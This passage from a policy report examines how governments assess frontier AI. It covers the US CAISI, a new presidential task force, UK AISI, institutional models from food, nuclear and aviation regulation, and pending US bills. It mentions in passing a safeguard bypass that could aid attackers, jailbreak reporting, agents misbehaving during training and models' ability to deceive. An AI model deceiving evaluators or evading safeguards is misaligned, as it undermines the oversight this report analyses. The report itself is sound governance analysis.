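CAISI's advice might not have led to a better decision, and its unpublished results may have supported the controls. But the decision depended on a technical question, how much the bypass would help an attacker, and outsiders can't tell whether a technical assessment affected the answer. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its process and standards for restricting advanced models, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

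### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. MeriTalk also reports a 120-day period but doesn't give its start date. If it began when the group was created, the recommendations are due on 1 February.

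At its first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability".

The study is meant to cover more than the reviews under Executive Order 14409, which focus on hacking. In November the White House still described it as a study the president had commissioned, so there was no result yet to judge.

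The council may find it hard to be seen as independent because one member, Sacks, reportedly took part in the contest over Mythos and Fable. His knowledge of the industry could help the council, but readers will want to know how much of the text he influenced and whether members can publish a dissent.

Clayton's two jobs are also in tension, because he oversees the agencies that judge who might misuse AI while his task force recommends what the government should do about it. American intelligence standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, and the Iraq case shows why. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment was part of an effort to treat AI safety as a national security matter for officials to settle in secret.

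The task force could also make assessors less dependent on companies. Its leaders have warned developers they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and Stan reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to MeriTalk, Clayton has said the group is considering making such reports mandatory, which would give the government information that companies now mostly choose whether to share. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

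### Does closeness to power help?

Some people think moving CAISSI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. The White House official who described the October plan said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions. The Mythos and Fable episode supports this argument, since a tester that decision-makers can ignore has little effect, even if it is independent.

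The British institute's record suggests that an assessor can have influence in government and still publish its findings. Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer says the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. AISI published test results for two Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 and its study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, so it publishes findings on American models too.

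Leung can take the institute's findings to the prime minister while her colleagues continue to test and publish. But if CAISSI's leaders moved into the White House, the three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. They might have more chances to warn the president, but the public would be less likely to learn what the warning was. Their influence would also depend on staying in favour, and Burns lost his job after four days.

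Leung's dual role has its own risks, because someone who helps shape a policy may find it harder to report evidence against it. UK AISI also belongs to the science department, which signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to help bring AI into public services and the wider economy. NISA was similarly part of a ministry that promoted the industry NISA regulated. UK AISI has published unwelcome findings about both companies' models, but none so far seems to have threatened a deal that British ministers wanted.

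## Which institutional designs have worked elsewhere, and would they suit AI?

Regulators of food, reactors and aircraft have also had to keep their assessors both independent and relevant. They have tried several arrangements over the past 70 years, and current proposals for AI borrow from most of them. An arrangement that works for reactors may still fail for AI if it relies on something AI oversight lacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an oversight body for AI would have no guaranteed access to models, few skilled testers to hire and no settled science of measurement.

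### Separating assessment from management

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that regulators let policy preferences influence their estimates of cancer risk. An industry group wanted a central panel of scientists, outside the regulatory agencies, to make the estimates instead. Congress paid for a study of the idea, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, better known as the Red Book.

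The Red Book committee rejected the central panel. It recommended that agencies both assess risks and decide what to do about them, but keep the two jobs distinct. They would publish a written assessment before making a decision and ask outside scientists to review it. The committee also found many points in a typical assessment where evidence is lacking and someone has to choose an assumption, such as whether a chemical that gives rats tumours at high doses also harms people at low ones. It wanted agencies to write rules for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick the assumption that gave the answer they wanted. People who assess AI make similar choices, such as how much computing power to allow a model during a test. They could publish their rules even when the test has to stay secret.

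After the BSE crisis, the European Union set up a food safety authority, EFSA, in 2002 to assess risks, and left decisions about how to manage them to the Commission and member states. This split makes it easier to see when politicians depart from the scientific advice. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Several governments still opposed it, and in 2017 the EU renewed its approval for five years instead of the 15 that the Commission had first proposed.

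EFSA has also issued findings that industry disliked. In 2023 it cut the daily intake it considers safe for bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, by a factor of 20,000. The EU's medicines agency disagreed with the method, and EU law required the two agencies to explain their disagreement in a published document.

EFSA still depends on companies for much of its evidence, because manufacturers pay for most safety studies of their own products. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to notify EFSA of each study when they commission it, which makes it harder to withhold a study with unwelcome results. If AI developers had to register their tests in a similar way, assessors could see which results were missing.

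Two later reports from the US National Research Council showed what can go wrong when assessors work too far from decision-makers. *Understanding Risk* (1996) warned that a technically sound analysis is of little use if it answers a question nobody needs answered. *Science and Decisions* (2009) found that major assessments at the Environmental Protection Agency could take more than ten years. One, of the solvent trichloroethylene, had been in progress since the 1980s. The report recommended that decision-makers list their options at the start, so that assessors would study only what might help them choose.

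A minister deciding whether to delay an AI release by a month needs to know what a month of testing could reveal, which she won't learn from a two-year study of AI risk to 2050. She should be able to choose the question an assessment addresses, but not edit its findings.

In the American cyber reviews, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. To separate these jobs, the Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

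The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money. A bigger drawback is that the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking part of their own sponsor. They would probably catch technical mistakes but might hesitate to challenge a standard that suited the department's leaders. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a research centre of this kind at the Commerce Department, whose staff could check the NSA's work from outside the Pentagon.

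### A committee with a legal right to be heard

In June 1956 a committee of reactor experts told the US Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law. The committee had to review every application for a power reactor, and the commission had to publish the committee's reports, though it could still reject the advice.

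The committee now advises the NRC, the nuclear regulator. It has up to 15 part-time members and can take up safety topics it chooses itself. It costs far less than a full agency, but its reviews lengthen licensing.

The committee's advice hasn't always reached the people who needed it. In 1977 one member, Jesse Ebersole, asked during a licence review whether a misleading water-level reading could lead operators to cut off emergency cooling too soon. Operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake in 1979 because nobody had passed the warning to plants already running. An advisory committee therefore needs someone whose job is to follow up its questions.

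Legal status has given the committee some protection. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum its statutory duties required, but only Congress could abolish those duties. By contrast, no law required CAISI to publish reports, so officials were able to stop them with an instruction.

The closest AI equivalent is the EU's scientific panel, which can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The US has no such body. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology can study AI risk, but the president can dismiss its members at any time, and they have no right to review a model before release. Mengesha suggests that an independent technical panel with rotating members could choose the scenarios for a registry of crisis plans, to limit the influence of any one company or agency.

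The link to licensing would be the hardest feature to copy. The reactor committee reports before the NRC grants a licence, and American AI developers don't need a licence. It would also be hard to find 15 people who understand frontier models and have no financial tie to a developer.

### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can demand documents and testimony but can't fine anyone or change rules. Manufacturers and airlines help its staff gather facts, though they take no part in the final analysis. Courts can't use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

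An outside investigator can question assumptions that a company and its regulator share. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault in the MCAS flight-control software, even with several alarms sounding at once. Boeing had relied on this assumption, and the FAA had accepted it.

The board has about 400 staff, costs roughly $140m a year and counts more than 80% of its recommendations as accepted. That rate suggests influence, but it doesn't show how many lives the changes saved, and the recommendations not accepted can be among the most important. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that stops trains automatically. Congress did not require it until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished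 installing it in December 2020.

A Republican bill of November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It would have no regulatory power, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, and the board would publish its criteria for choosing which incidents to investigate.

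The bill's main weakness is that it would put the board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Homeland Security had a similar board for cyber incidents, but dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board created by Congress would be harder to disband, but its investigators might still hesitate to blame CISA.

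Investigators of AI incidents would also need evidence comparable to a flight recorder's data, such as logs of what an agent did and what instructions it received. Developers don't always keep such logs, and if the agent runs on a downloaded model, perhaps nobody has them. Incidents are also hard to classify. Mengesha notes that nuclear authorities share a standard vocabulary for describing them, whereas harm from AI can cross several categories.

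An accident investigator can't prevent the first catastrophe, so near misses matter a great deal. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report theirs in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar scheme might persuade staff at AI companies to report problems their employers would prefer to keep quiet.

### International synthesis that governments approve

Governments created the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, in 1988. Scientists volunteer to write its reports, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with the scientists present to make sure it matches the underlying chapters. A government that has approved the text will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations. The first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate treaty of 1992. But emissions kept rising afterwards, so agreement on the evidence did not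 lead governments to do enough about climate change.

Line-by-line approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut a summary's figures that compared emissions from different groups of countries. Extensive review doesn't catch every mistake either. The 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC did not correct the error until 2010.

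The main obstacle to using the IPCC's design for AI is its speed. A full IPCC cycle takes about seven years. Seven years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its best model was GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph. Evidence on AI is also harder to check, because much of the data on frontier models belongs to a few companies, while climate scientists can check one another's temperature records.

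The UN General Assembly chose a quicker arrangement in August 2025, when it created an independent scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are due to report every year, without line-by-line approval by governments. The *International AI Safety Report* is produced in a similar way. Skipping this approval saves time but weakens political support. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026.

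### Making the operator prove that it is safe

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant in Britain has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation then look for weaknesses in it. The company must also show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, which knows the plant best.

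The regulator publishes numerical targets to guide its inspectors. It aims to keep the yearly chance that accidents at a site will cause 100 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million, and says the chance at a new plant should be no higher than 1 in 100,000. Inspectors also expect physical barriers that would hold even if the probability estimate were wrong.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance, combine firm requirements about unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. This combination is hard to apply to AI. Developers train models rather than specify every part of them, so they can rarely guarantee that a model will never do something.

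A safety case might claim that a new model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The developer could use a laboratory trial to argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or expert red-teaming to argue that its safeguards will stop anyone who asks. But if experts fail to defeat the safeguards in seven hours, that doesn't show that a determined group would fail in seven hundred. An inspector would have to understand the tests well enough to recognise this limitation.

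Safety cases are popular, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is limited. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that few studies had tested whether they work, and that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The loss of a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, supports her concern. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that a type with 30 years of service must be safe. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when it presented the work as complete.

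Safety cases also take a long time. British regulators spent about five years on the reactor design for the Hinkley Point C power station before accepting it in December 2012. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that time, so a safety case for AI would have to be much shorter and easy to update.

Touzet and colleagues also warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a safety case doesn't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate the likelihood and severity of each. They outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The uncertainty in current cyber models makes this impractical for now, since a developer whose estimate ranged from $10m to $800m could claim to meet many different limits.

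### American proposals in 2026

Several bills would strengthen American assessment, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its new session begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will largely decide which ideas Congress takes up again.

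| Bill | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law, with $20m a year | A House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | Gives CAISI $100m and requires audits by licensed private bodies | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and transparency reports | Introduced in July; under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Makes NSA review compulsory before release | Introduced in November |
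| ROOT CAUSE Act | Creates a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents | Introduced in November |

The AI Security and Innovation Act had the smoothest start, with unanimous backing from the House science committee on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20m a year "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100m, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits new spending. The $20m is twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, but the Institute for Progress estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would cost $26m.

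The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary. CAISI's director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access might have given CAISI more influence over June's decision on Mythos and Fable.

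The bill would give the centre less protection from political pressure. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term, and the director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

The bill would also bar any American government body from using information that a developer shares with the centre about an activity to regulate that activity. This would encourage companies to be open, but if a tester found a serious danger in a company's documents, regulators might be unable to use the evidence. The NTSB's arrangement is better, because its conclusions cannot be used in damages suits but can still lead the FAA to write new rules.

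The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger body, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run. Its director could call emergency meetings of senior security officials and put warnings in the president's daily briefing. The proposal also raises the possibility of an incident-reporting system, modelled on the NTSB, with powers to demand evidence. After three years the Government Accountability Office would review the centre's effectiveness, and the National Academies would examine its science. These reviews would be valuable because outsiders would otherwise struggle to check a body that kept most of its evidence secret.

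None of these changes would require a developer to submit a model for testing, though the American AI Security Act would, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

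This deadline protects companies from endless delay, but thorough reviews then depend on having enough staff to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations. Suppose that five companies each release four covered models a year, and that each review takes one team 30 days. Two teams could complete those 600 days of work in a year if releases were evenly spaced, but releases cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on 22 September 2026. Had five arrived that day, two teams could have reviewed only four within the 60 days, and the fifth would have reached its deadline untested.

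### Who should do the testing?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have licensed private auditors judge whether a developer's precautions against "catastrophic risk" are adequate. The term includes risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1bn in property damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Delphi study.

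The draft also mixes assessment with management. It defines an acceptable level of precaution as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can estimate the chance that safeguards will fail, but weighing a possible epidemic against faster drug discovery is a political choice that a private firm has no mandate to make. Transformer notes that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

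The FRONTIER Act takes its audits and transparency reports from this draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since been revising it. Her November outline would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

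Private auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, suggests how to reduce this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The same payment rules could apply to AI, although a model's ability to deceive is much harder to measure than smoke.

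The industry's approach leaves more choice with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors can check whether a company's own tests support its conclusions, and that developers may decide when and how deeply to involve them. Companies have since offered somewhat more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

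Embedded evaluators could see problems that never appear in a finished model, such as an agent misbehaving during training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s. It employs them itself and limits how long each can stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Embedded staff can lose their independence even when a regulator employs them. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Embedded evaluators would be in a weaker position than either group if the AI company chose and paid them and could dismiss them.

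Government testers avoid some of these conflicts. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so a public body might assess them faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, says that outside firms lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. But private firms could examine the many ordinary uses of AI that a small government team would never reach.

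Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build an industry of AI testing firms. The institute would maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard and help write the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. This work would continue even if the US government again blocked early access to American models.

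Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the wider role would require a political decision to change the institute's remit and could overstretch its technical staff. It would also give the institute an interest in the success of an industry whose work it might need to criticise, and which the government hopes will be worth nearly £20bn a year by 2030. If every firm used Inspect in the same way, a flaw in the software could also mislead them all.

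### Objections to stronger bodies

Compulsory testing would slow releases. A 60-day review would be more than four times as long as the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its public release, and network defenders would have to wait too. An assessor could shorten the delay by starting tests before the developer finishes the model, and could give defenders early access. The remaining delay would be easier to justify for an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw after release.

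A government laboratory could also leak a model or company secrets. The Federation of American Scientists takes this risk seriously because some tests require a copy of the model itself, which foreign governments would try to steal. It proposes a small, highly secure computing centre cut off from outside networks, and accepts that the assessor should not hold such copies if the centre cannot be built in time. Testers can do much of the other work remotely on the company's own computers. The secure centre would still be a valuable target, and UK AISI's July incident showed that a capable testing body can lose track of what is leaving its systems.

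Regulation could also entrench large firms. If a full review cost a developer $10m, that would be 10% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $100m, but 0.02% for one that earns $50bn. The draft Great American AI Act exempts companies with revenue of $50m or less and models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. Exemptions protect small companies, but they also allow a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous to escape review. Paying for the tests from public funds would reduce the burden without creating that gap, though taxpayers would then subsidise some very rich companies.

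A powerful assessor can also be confidently wrong, and companies may then treat its approval as proof of safety. Having several assessors helps only if they use different tests. They would also need to publish their methods, or at least show them to outsiders with security clearance.

The authority could also treat developers unfairly. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, as they treated Anthropic's Fable 5. Written criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder to hide. Without them, a government hostile to a developer could use compulsory review against it more easily than export controls.

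### How the designs compare

| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Nearest AI proposal | Condition AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assessment and management | Decision-makers shape the finding | Assessors answer the wrong question or take too long | Research centres that check the NSA's standard | An outside assessor with secure funding and guaranteed access |
| Standing statutory committee | An agency hides expert doubts | The agency rejects the advice, or nobody follows it up | The EU's scientific panel | In the US, a licensing decision to advise on |
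| Accident investigator without regulatory power | The same accident happens again because nobody learned the cause | The first catastrophe, and recommendations that nobody adopts | ROOT CAUSE Act | Compulsory reporting and reliable logs |
| Synthesis that governments approve | Governments dispute the basic evidence | Slow reports, cautious wording and no duty to act | The UN scientific panel, though without line-by-line approval | Public data and a slow-moving subject |
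| Safety case | The regulator has to find every danger by itself | A persuasive document that misses the danger | Audits under the FRONTIER Act | An expert regulator and agreed ways to measure safety |
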